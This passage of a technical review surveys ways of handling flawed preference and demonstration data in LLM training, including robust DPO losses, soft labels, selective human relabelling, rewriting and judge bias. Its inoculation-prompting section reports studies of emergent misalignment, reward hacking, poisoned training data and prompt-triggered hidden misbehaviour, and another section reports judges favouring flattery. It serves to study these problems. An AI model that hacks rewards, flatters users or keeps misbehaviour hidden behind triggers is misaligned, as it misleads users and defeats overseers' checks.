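Simple distillation doesn't explain Yang and colleagues' results. GPT-4o-mini also did the one-to-one rewriting and the one-step merging, so if its writing were enough, those versions should have gained too. But reconstruction uses GPT-4o-mini many more times to check and revise each example, so more of the model's judgement goes into the data.

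The reconstructed examples also show little sign of careful repair. Several people audited 30 of them against their sources, and only 14 passed all five criteria. The questions were clear in 28 cases, but only 18 answers were consistent with the sources and free of unsupported additions. An example combining La Paz with botany, which the researchers had previously showcased, failed four of the five criteria. The audit is small, but it suggests that many of the examples behind the higher scores were not faithful to their sources.

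About 152,000 of the original 300,932 examples came from two collections generated by OpenAI models rather than people. Yang and colleagues add that reconstruction may have changed the mix of tasks, so the gains can't all be attributed to better quality.

A simple control would separate the two explanations. The reviser writes two answers to every flagged prompt, one with the human answer in its input and one without, and the developer trains a model on each set. If both models do equally well, the human answers contributed nothing and the supposed repair is distillation. If the first does better, some of the human content was useful. The answers in the two sets should be similar in length, since length could affect the scores. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues ran this control.

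Another control is to use a reviser no stronger than the model in training. ILR takes its replacements from copies of the same base model, so its gains can't come from distilling a stronger one. However, the model writes each replacement from the prompt alone, and the original demonstration is only compared with the result, so ILR doesn't really repair answers either. It shows that a model's own answers can improve its training set when someone checks them.

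To decide between rewriting and dropping, a developer also needs to compare the rewritten set with one that drops the flagged prompts and adds an equal number of good demonstrations on similar topics. Training on the rewritten answers could work better than training on the originals but worse than training on this replacement set.

### Rewriting and filtering in pretraining

Researchers have tested rewriting and filtering more directly on pretraining data, the text a model learns from before any human feedback. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (Fujii, Tajima and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a collection of Python code, using the same 70-billion-parameter model for both. Scoring each snippet from 0 to 10 and dropping those below 6 added less than one point on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with a much simpler filter. Rewriting the snippets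 added about 14 points and took 22% more computation than scoring.

Rewriting produced these gains on code that had already been filtered. Fujii and colleagues first discarded code that wouldn't compile or that broke too many style rules, which removed about 41% of the snippets. The first stage of rewriting worked better on the filtered code than on the raw collection.

Distillation is a plausible explanation for the gains, since the rewriter was almost nine times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its output. Besides tidying the code, the rewriter replaced slow algorithms with faster ones and turned trivial snippets into useful examples. Fujii and colleagues argue that the gains don't come from distilling instruction-following, because the data contain only code, but a model can still learn to program from a stronger model's code.

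Fujii and colleagues also acknowledge that the data may reflect the rewriter's preferences, such as how it names variables. In their own tests, the first stage of rewriting lowered scores on MBPP, another programming test, by about ten points, apparently because the model had learned tidier function names than the test expected. They concluded that the mismatch hid the model's true ability, so they excluded MBPP from the evaluation.

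In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) found that the benefit of rewriting depended heavily on the quality of the original text. They took two sets of Portuguese web text, one with high scores for educational or scientific content and one with low scores, and had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite both in four styles. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the text, rewriting added 3.4 points with the better set and only 0.5 with the worse one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

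The rewritten sets had about four times as much unique text as the unchanged sets, which were repeated during training. That may explain part of the gain, but not the gap between good and bad sources, because both had the same advantage. The pattern was much weaker in a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and each result comes from one run. Rewriting good source text also lowered the larger model's general knowledge score from 48.2 to 44.8, and Almeida and colleagues suspect that rewriting distorted some facts.

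The most direct comparison of rewriting with dropping is *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It uses a small model that extracts the main text from a web page, then keeps it, cuts parts of it, deletes it or rewrites it. The model was trained to rewrite only pages that were too messy to save by cutting but had some educational value. Yu and colleagues switched off each operation in turn and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the resulting text.

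| Operation switched off | Change in average test score |
|---|---|
| Cutting out parts | -2.4% |
| Rewriting | -7.8% |
| Deleting | -8.8% |

With rewriting switched off, the pages that the model would have rewritten drop out of the data, so the 7.8% loss shows that rewriting those pages was better than dropping them. Switching off deletion causes a similar loss, which shows that deleting many other pages was better than keeping them. A good policy seems to be to rewrite pages that are informative but badly written and delete those with no useful information.

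ReScraper has 0.6 billion parameters, fewer than the 1.4 billion of the model it prepared data for, but this doesn't rule out distillation. ReScraper was built from an already trained language model and learned from the outputs of three others, while the larger model was trained from scratch.

### What does not carry over to human feedback

One recent result seems to make the choice between rewriting and dropping unnecessary. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped when models were small or training was short. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw text than on any filtered version. With enough training, even adding documents with their words in random order helped.

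Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole web archive, training on the raw text would overtake training on text from a standard filter at around $10^{30}$ computing operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Filtering therefore still helps when computing power is limited. They did not test whether the result holds for fine-tuning on human feedback.

There is good reason to think it doesn't. A large model can learn from junk without harm if it can distinguish junk from good text, because it then learns separately how each continues. Mohri and colleagues expect real damage from text that gives a wrong answer in a normal setting, such as repeated claims that the capital of France is Copenhagen. They found little such text when they checked web pages on subjects such as astronomy and genetics. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those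 that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

A flawed demonstration is usually harmful because nothing in its normal-looking prompt signals that a bad answer will follow, so the model learns to give that answer. In an experiment with shuffled documents, the model trained on them lost its advantage when predicting the first word of a document, where it could not yet tell whether the rest would be in order.

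Demonstration sets are also far smaller than pretraining sets. OpenAI's early SFT set covered about 13,000 prompts, so a few hundred bad demonstrations on one subject could be most of the model's examples of how to answer questions about it. Deleting them might leave almost no examples on that subject, which is a better argument for rewriting than anything in the pretraining results. But there would also be few good human answers on the subject to offset a reviser's mistakes.

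Finally, a demonstration records how a person thought the model should answer, whereas a rewritten web page only has to be useful for training. Rewriting a demonstration can improve the answer but change its style or viewpoint, or even pass on a hidden trait of the revising model, and none of the test scores above would reveal this. On questions of taste or values, a developer who wants to know what people think would do better to drop the bad answer and ask another person.

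## What can be done besides correcting and discarding?

Developers who can't reliably identify which labels are wrong may still know roughly what share are, and can adjust the training to account for it. Developers can also record a disagreement instead of settling it, pay people to recheck only the most doubtful pairs, or change the prompts so that the model learns less from a flawed answer.

### Adjusting the loss for random errors

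Training lowers a *loss*, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the labels. If the model gives the recorded winner of a pair a probability $q$ of winning, the DPO loss is $L = -\log q$. With the label reversed, it would be $L' = -\log(1-q)$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace $L$ with a combination of the two:

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-p)L - pL'}{1-2p}$$

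If chance flips each label with probability $p$, this loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. To see why, let $L_c$ be the ordinary loss with the correct label and $L_w$ the loss with the wrong one. The average is

$$(1-p)\,\frac{(1-p)L_c - pL_w}{1-2p} + p\,\frac{(1-p)L_w - pL_c}{1-2p} = \frac{(1-p)^2-p^2}{1-2p}\,L_c = L_c$$

If the model gives the sensible answer a 75% chance of winning in the pair about what to buy a dog for Christmas, the ordinary loss is 0.288 for a right label and 1.386 for a wrong one. With $p = 0.2$, the corrected loss is $(0.8 \times 0.288 - 0.2 \times 1.386)/0.6 = -0.08$ for the right label and 1.75 for the wrong one. With four right labels for every wrong one, the corrected loss averages 0.29, the same as the ordinary DPO loss for a right label.

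The next table shows how far each loss moves the model on this pair. Positive steps move it toward the sensible answer, and 1 is the largest step ordinary DPO can take. Conservative DPO is an older method that uses the loss $(1-p)L + pL'$.

| Loss | Step if label is right | Step if label is wrong | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with no wrong labels | +0.25 | none | +0.25 |
| DPO | +0.25 | -0.75 | +0.05 |
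| Conservative DPO | +0.05 | -0.55 | -0.07 |
| Robust DPO | +0.58 | -1.08 | +0.25 |

Ordinary DPO has almost stopped learning once the model gives the sensible answer a 75% chance of winning, because that answer wins only 80% of the recorded comparisons. Conservative DPO would lower that probability to 68%, where it settles. Robust DPO restores the average update that correct labels would give, but each wrong label pushes the model further in the wrong direction than it does under ordinary DPO.

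For that reason, the correction can't recover the information that wrong labels destroy. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which agrees with the signal formula. At $p = 0.2$, that is 2.8 times as many. Flipping or discarding can do better, because a good detector adds information about individual labels.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. With 40% of the labels swapped, robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. On HH, with an assumed $p$ of 0.1, robust DPO improved a Llama model's win rate over its SFT starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

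This approach requires a value for $p$, the share of labels reversed by mistake. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and mistakes reverse a fifth of the labels, so that A wins 56% of recorded comparisons. A developer who assumes $p = 0.2$ recovers the true figure, since $(0.56-0.2)/0.6 = 0.6$. Assuming 0.1 gives 57.5%, which is slightly too low. Using the 39% that Cleanlab flagged in HH would give 77%, and assuming 44% or more would train the model as if everyone preferred A. Underestimating $p$ is therefore safer than overestimating it, which can make a difference in taste look like a consensus.

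Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing $p$ by cross-validation, that is, by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. Random errors in the held-out labels don't change which model scores best, but errors that labellers share can, as Brodley and Friedl warned.

Much also depends on whether the training errors are random. An adjusted loss worked well when Kong and colleagues swapped labels at random, but it only slowed DPO's decline in Ye and colleagues' maths tests, where the errors came from a weak model's judgement.

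### Letting the error rate vary

Labellers make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair. Their estimator is a simple logistic model that looks at the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the language model scores them. Training alternates between this estimator and the language model, using the loss

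$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon(1-q)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for a possible flip. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the wrong label on the dog pair produces a step of 0.32 instead of 0.75. The step shrinks to zero at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and reverses direction above that, so the method can keep, ignore or flip a label by degrees, much like Javanmard and colleagues' weights.

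However, the estimator's features are the same whichever answer the labeller chose. It can therefore learn that labellers err more often when two answers differ greatly in length, but not that they wrongly favour the longer one. This means it misses the kind of systematic error that does the most harm. The proof that the method recovers the clean-data solution also assumes that the flip probabilities are accurate.

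*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues) treats wrong labels as rare outliers. Its method, R3M, adds a correction $\delta_i$ to each pair's score gap and penalizes it by $\lambda|\delta_i|$, which keeps most corrections at zero. If the recorded winner's lead is too small, $\delta_i$ makes up the shortfall. Working through the formula shows that this caps the step at $\lambda$, however strongly the model disagrees with the label. Under ordinary DPO, the wrong label on the dog pair moves the model three times as far as a right one. With a cap of 0.2, they move it equally far, so four right labels outweigh one wrong one.

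Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can learn the reward as accurately as if there were no outliers, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. That condition fails if the share of wrong labels stays at, say, 20% as the dataset grows. In their experiments, R3M beat standard training on three simulated robots under every kind of error they tried, including reversed labels on the clearest pairs. A DPO version also beat ordinary DPO at dialogue and summarisation, as judged by Claude 3.

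SelectiveRM, a reward model that Pan and colleagues propose, selects during training which examples to leave out. It uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items with the least total mismatch. Here it matches recorded labels to the model's own scores, and the mismatch is larger if the two texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the score. The method matches only a fixed share of the data, ideally about $1-p$, and leaves the examples with the largest mismatch out of that training step.

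Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the mean squared error on unaltered test labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best of 15 rival methods | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM's lead over the best rival is small, so most of the gain comes from allowing for errors in the feedback, whichever method is used. The language model Qwen2.5-7B was also slightly safer when trained with SelectiveRM's scores, rising from 0.727 to 0.745 on the HarmBench safety test.

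SelectiveRM is really a flexible form of discarding. It assumes that a correct label agrees with the labels on similar texts, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. If most labellers share a bias, their biased labels agree with each other and stay in the data.

A simpler idea is to give less weight to comparisons that look unreliable, for instance because the labeller was tired or had limited English. Li tried more than ten such signals on six datasets of subjective preferences. On four of them, the best signal changed the average log loss by at most 0.0002, where pure guessing scores 0.69, and statistical tests showed that any effect was smaller than 0.005. For the other two, an older Arena release and UltraFeedback, Li reports only that weighting hurt in the results table, but describes all six effects as equivalent to zero in the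 text.

This is good evidence that these signals don't help predict which answer people choose. But some comparisons may still be more reliable than others, since someone's English proficiency may be a poor guide to whether they made a mistake. Weighting the judges may also still help. On benchmarks with known answers, Li found that weighting AI judges by their accuracy cut the calibrated loss by roughly 30% to 70% compared with counting their votes equally. Li also measured predictions, not the quality of a language model trained on the weighted data.

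### Recording a split vote

When several people have judged the same pair, the developer can train on the split itself. If three of five labellers prefer A, the soft label is 0.6, and the loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

where $q$ is now the model's probability that A wins. This loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$. A model that already gives A a 75% chance would move back towards 60%. Training on the five votes as separate examples has the same average effect, so a soft label is an improvement only over a developer's usual habit of combining votes into one winner.

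Conservative DPO with $p = 0.4$ has the same formula as training on soft labels, but it treats every pair alike, while a soft label reflects whether the labellers were split or unanimous.

Soft labels preserve annotators' accidental errors as well as their differences of opinion. If a fifth of the votes are such errors, correcting for them changes a soft label of 0.6 to about 0.67. Five votes also give only a rough estimate of how opinion is split. If the population splits 60 to 40 in favour of A, a majority of five random annotators will favour B 32% of the time. Labelling more pairs once usually gives more signal than labelling fewer pairs repeatedly, so soft labels make most sense where repeated votes already exist, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, or where the disagreement itself matters.

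Even an accurate soft label doesn't make the model divide its answers 60 to 40. In DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a label that gives A a 60% chance of beating B multiplies the model's odds of writing A instead of B by about 58 ($1.5^{10}$). The minority's votes limit how far the model moves, but most users will still get the majority's answer.

### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

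People can settle some cases that no formula can, but their time is expensive. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to decide which pairs people should see:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a written description of what counts as a good answer.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The method sorts the pairs by how far the labelled winner leads. Where the lead is large, GPT-4o was probably right. Where it is strongly negative, the label contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, and the method flips it automatically.
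4. People label a batch of pairs starting just above the automatic flips, where GPT-4o is least accurate.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted four times, together with GPT-4o's more trustworthy labels. The cycle then repeats.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. People labeled 6% of the pairs in HH (nearly 10,000) and 7% of those in a collection of Reddit summaries. Accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. In a related test without human labels, five rounds on HH raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

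They then trained models with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives the share of test prompts on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the DPO model's response to the SFT model's.

| Labels | HH | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Full "human" labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |

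RLTHF did better than full human annotation, but some of the "human" labels in the fourth row had been changed to match a model's judgments. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of HH and 20% of the summaries. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout, and used them whenever RLTHF called for a human label. So the experiment shows that RLTHF can closely reproduce a model-cleaned dataset from a small part of it, but making that dataset took all the original human labels.

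Xu and colleagues explain that this preparation was needed because mistakes in the original labels tend to fall among the same difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Real labellers would therefore make more mistakes than usual on the pairs that count four times. A developer could reduce this risk by asking two or three people about each of these pairs, which is affordable when only 6% of the data needs checking.

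The last two rows also add to the evidence on flipping. Flipping a quarter of the pairs in HH raised the win rate by 4.7 points, although in PrefCleanBench, flipping the pairs that a similar detector flagged made the trained model worse. Xu and colleagues didn't test deleting the pairs they flipped.

### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting leaves a flawed answer in the data and changes the prompt to request the flaw. If many demonstrations flatter the user, the developer adds an instruction such as "praise the user's work whatever its quality" to those prompts and fine-tunes as usual. Real users' prompts don't contain the instruction, so the model should flatter them less.

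Two papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method in October 2025. In one, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Deleting the flawed examples would have left no training data, because every example was in Spanish.

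Tan and colleagues think the method works by making the flaw less surprising. SFT changes a model most where the training answer was unlikely, so if the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training does little to change how the model answers in general. Consistent with this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that instructions that bring out the flaw more strongly before training protect better against it. Across four settings, the method reduced unwanted behaviour without much loss of the intended skills.

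Tan and colleagues also tested emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave broadly. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also give malicious advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broader misbehaviour, but the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction therefore has to describe the flaw the developer wants to prevent.

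*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports a rival explanation, that part of the benefit comes from training with any fixed prompt and then removing it. This can't explain all of the benefit, because a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the flaw gave no protection in Tan and colleagues' insecure-code test.

Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The evidence on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, is mixed. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculated models that learned to hack showed about as little broader misalignment as models that never learned to hack. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites another 2026 result in which inoculation only partly protected against the hacking itself during reinforcement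 learning.

The main danger is that the flaw can still be triggered. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when given the inoculation prompt again. Harmless prompts of a similar form could also trigger the misbehaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. If flattery worked the same way, a request for honest criticism could make the model flatter more. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own outputs or on answers that included reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

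Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in a more familiar method, leaving bad examples in and outnumbering them with good ones. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another test, a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples still misbehaved when prompts resembled coding tasks. These flaws were deliberate and tied to an obvious cue, unlike random errors. But real feedback can contain such cues too, and a developer who can find the bad examples tied to them has good reason to delete those examples.

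Several 2026 papers try to make inoculation safer. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* tests a further round of training that teaches the model to answer the same way with the inoculation instruction as it does without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* adds the instruction to only some of the training data. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* replaces ordinary words in the instruction with an invented token. All three new prompts containing the token increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction often did too. Another group replaced the instruction with a small add-on to the network, which users can't type into a prompt, and reported fewer unexpected triggers.

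## How do a reviser's own preferences enter the data?

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of equally accurate answers, each with one answer in style A and one in style B. They choose A 600 times and B 400 times. A developer then checks the labels with a judge that always favours A and therefore flags all 400 votes for B. Flipping those labels leaves 1,000 votes, discarding them leaves 600, and in both cases every remaining vote is for A.

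This is *laundered bias*, in which a reviser's or judge's own preference enters the data and then counts as human feedback. Flipping can be detected because 400 labels no longer match what people clicked. After discarding, all 600 remaining labels still match, so an auditor would need the deleted votes to see the bias.

Few judges are this extreme. The next table covers judges that favour A on a fixed share of pairs, regardless of what the person chose. It shows the results when the developer either flips or discards every label the judge disputes.

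| Judge favours A on | Votes for A and B after flipping | Votes for A and B after discarding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 500 and 500 (50% for A) | 300 and 200 (60% for A) |
| 80% of pairs | 800 and 200 (80% for A) | 480 and 80 (86% for A) |
| 100% of pairs | 1,000 and 0 | 600 and 0 |

Flipping every disputed label replaces people's votes with the judge's. Discarding disputed labels keeps only the votes the judge agrees with, which multiplies people's odds by the judge's. In the middle row, people's odds of 1.5 to 1 and the judge's odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1. So although discarding is more cautious for any single label, it can leave the dataset more lopsided than flipping does if the judge leans the same way as the majority.

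### Choosing what to flag

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds a reward model for a minority culture by scoring the group's preference pairs with a general reward model and keeping only those where the general model disagrees with the group's label. The rationale is that these pairs contain what is distinctive about the group's preferences, while the rest teach generic ones. About a third to a half of the data remains. Cleaning methods usually treat strong disagreement between a model and a label as a sign of error, so a filter like those in PrefCleanBench would delete many of the same pairs as mislabelled. Some of them surely are mislabelled, but the general model's disagreement can't distinguish those from pairs that reflect the group's real preferences.

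Using several judges helps only partly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) combines judges to score a model's answers during training, and acknowledges that this reduces the effect of individual judges' quirks but not of the biases they share. It also drops the answers on which the judges disagree most, which could include one where a single judge correctly spots a safety problem that the others miss.

The best evidence that filters can remove particular groups' text, even without a rule against those groups, comes from pretraining data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more under-represented. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the list of blocked words behind C4, a large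 collection of web text, disproportionately removed African American Language. One cause, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), is that the software that identifies a text's language is unreliable on minority dialects.

### Choosing the new label

A judge that relabels pairs can be biased by things unrelated to the answers' quality, such as which answer comes first in the prompt. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that this position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, which is also when people's votes are most likely to reflect taste. Shuffling the order makes the bias mostly random noise. If the chosen answer always comes first, a judge that favours the first position will confirm bad labels, and one that favours the second will overturn good ones.

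A reviser may also favor answers it wrote itself. Most preference pairs contain answers written by models, so some of them may be the reviser's own. A high win rate for those answers doesn't prove bias, since they may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies medical questions, therefore holds each answer fixed and compares the rank it gets from the model that wrote it with its average rank from outside judges. This test doesn't penalize a model for writing strong answers, and it can detect self-preference even when a model's answers are weak.

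*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of models' preferences with people's for features of the text itself: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate it and then rewrote them again to remove it, so that the two versions differed in little else. The study collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority with the choices of four reward models and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

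The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, but disagreement alone doesn't show bias. With flattery, the reward models disagreed with people on about 41% of pairs but chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, so their errors went in both directions. A better measure of bias is the gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version, which averaged 20.5 percentage points. The gap was large for jargon and vagueness, where the reward models also disagreed with people more than half the time.

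The three prompted judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used one of these judges to clean up sycophantic labels could easily have made the data more sycophantic, though newer judges may behave differently.

A model judge can also have a strong preference where people do not agree on one. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human raters of creative writing agreed with each other at rates near chance, while model judges strongly favoured text from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Most of the judges were older than reasoning models, so they probably had not learned this preference from such models' output. The paper suggests that they were responding to surface style, such as sentence length.

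### Do trained reward models inherit these biases?

A reward model can learn a bias from its training labels and strengthen it. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four of their reward models had trained. When only one answer contained jargon, it won only 54.4% of the time. Yet on the test pairs, the five features they studied had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and -0.12 with people's. Some of the bias in the Skywork labels may itself have come from a model, because the collection includes sets such as OffsetBias, which its creators built with language models, although Bharadwaj and colleagues call the labels human.

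Reward models also keep some preferences from before they see any labels, because developers usually build them by further training a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in the models' vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. Another, which the same developer built on Meta's Llama with the same preference data, favoured "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower.

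Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on the same data with the same settings. With 77,000 training pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models narrowed at first, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs. But models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs, and another group's Llama and Gemma models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original model, still differed from each other after more than 630,000.

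One-word answers are a narrow test, and they show how much reward models differ, not which is closer to people's preferences. But many revisers learn from far fewer labels than these reward models did. Kong and colleagues used about 50 clean pairs and Galatolo and Beloucif used 500, so revisers like theirs probably keep most of the original model's preferences. Reward models in a committee may also agree for reasons unrelated to the label if they were all built on the same language model.

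Careful human checking can keep these preferences from dominating. Liu and colleagues asked people to review the labels their filter had flipped, and people agreed with 92% of the flips, compared with only 57% of those proposed by an ordinary reward model. By the break-even rule, flipping is clearly better than discarding in the first case and worse in the second. The other 8% of the filter's flips could still be concentrated in one kind of pair.

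### Choosing the new words

A reviser's preferences can affect the data most when it rewrites text, because it chooses every word. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared model revisions with human ones. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

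The students' small changes moved the essays' meaning in varied directions. All three models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, towards text unlike any of the students' essays. This happened even when the models were told to make only minimal edits, and they still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives.

Some edits changed the argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. When the researchers told Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, it wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently. A model trained on that sentence as a demonstration would learn from a view that the student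 rejected.

A rewrite can also change who seems to have written a text. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on original texts to predict the writers' traits, which were known from questionnaires or other records. They then had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 polish the texts under neutral instructions such as "rephrase". The classifiers became less accurate, and their new errors tended to label the writers as older, male, Democratic and less empathic. The shifts were large for age and party (1.09 and 1.35 standard deviations) and small for gender and empathy (0.37 and 0.35).

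These guesses come from classifiers rather than human readers. A classifier may also default to one answer on unfamiliar text, so a shift towards "Democrat" doesn't show that the rewrites argue for Democratic policies. Still, rewriting removed some of what distinguished the authors from one another. If a developer rewrites demonstrations from a varied group of contractors, the results may all sound like the same kind of person.

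Sourati and colleagues also report that the rewrites preserved the texts' meaning, which seems to conflict with the reversed argument about self-driving cars. They compared numerical summaries of each text and its rewrite, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Such a score can stay high when a rewrite keeps the topic and most of the wording but swaps "perks" and "cons", so it is a weak check on whether a rewritten demonstration keeps its meaning.

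Rewriting models don't always have the expected biases. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, tested whether models favor length or a positive tone when improving argumentative texts, and found neither preference. The models shortened most texts, by about 5% to 37% on average depending on the collection, and lengthened only the very short ones. They also made the tone slightly more neutral. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewrite 79% of the time.

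Huber and Niklaus used some of the same student essays as Abdulhai and colleagues, who found 37% to 54% more positive language after general revisions. The two results may be compatible, because the models in that study also used 24% to 38% more negative language, and the two increases can largely cancel out in an overall tone score. The studies also used different models and instructions. A developer therefore can't assume that a reviser will make text longer or more positive and correct for that in advance. A 79% preference rate doesn't rule out bias either, since readers may prefer a smoother text without knowing what its author meant, and some changes may leave no visible trace.

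### Grading the result with a related model

A developer can miss the reviser's preferences in the data if the evaluator shares them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge model overrates models trained on data from that judge or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a "student", on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the two large models whose answers had trained them as judges.

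The leakage score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the two judges' average for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, so GPT-4o's rate is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The final score averages this percentage over both students.

| Judges | Score with Mistral students | Score with Qwen students |
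|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | -0.1% | 1.7% |

Two equally good students would produce a score of 23.6% if each won about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other's. A developer who saw only the 62% would mistake it for a real improvement.

The score measures only differences between two judges, so the near-zero scores in the last row don't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair. If the two have similar preferences, each would overrate the other's student as much as its own. Both disagree strongly with Gemini, which fits this explanation. Using a second judge from a different company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

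Leakage fell as the writer and judge became less closely related. The score was still about 19% to 22% when a model trained on the judge's answers wrote the data, 8.9% when the writer and judge were close versions in the same family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.8% when they were more distant versions. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of model-written answers in the training set, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

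The type of feedback also mattered. Fine-tuning on a model's answers gave the 23.6% above, whereas DPO on pairs the model had only labelled gave 5.2%. Leakage is therefore a greater concern when developers use a model to rewrite demonstrations than when they use it to flip labels.

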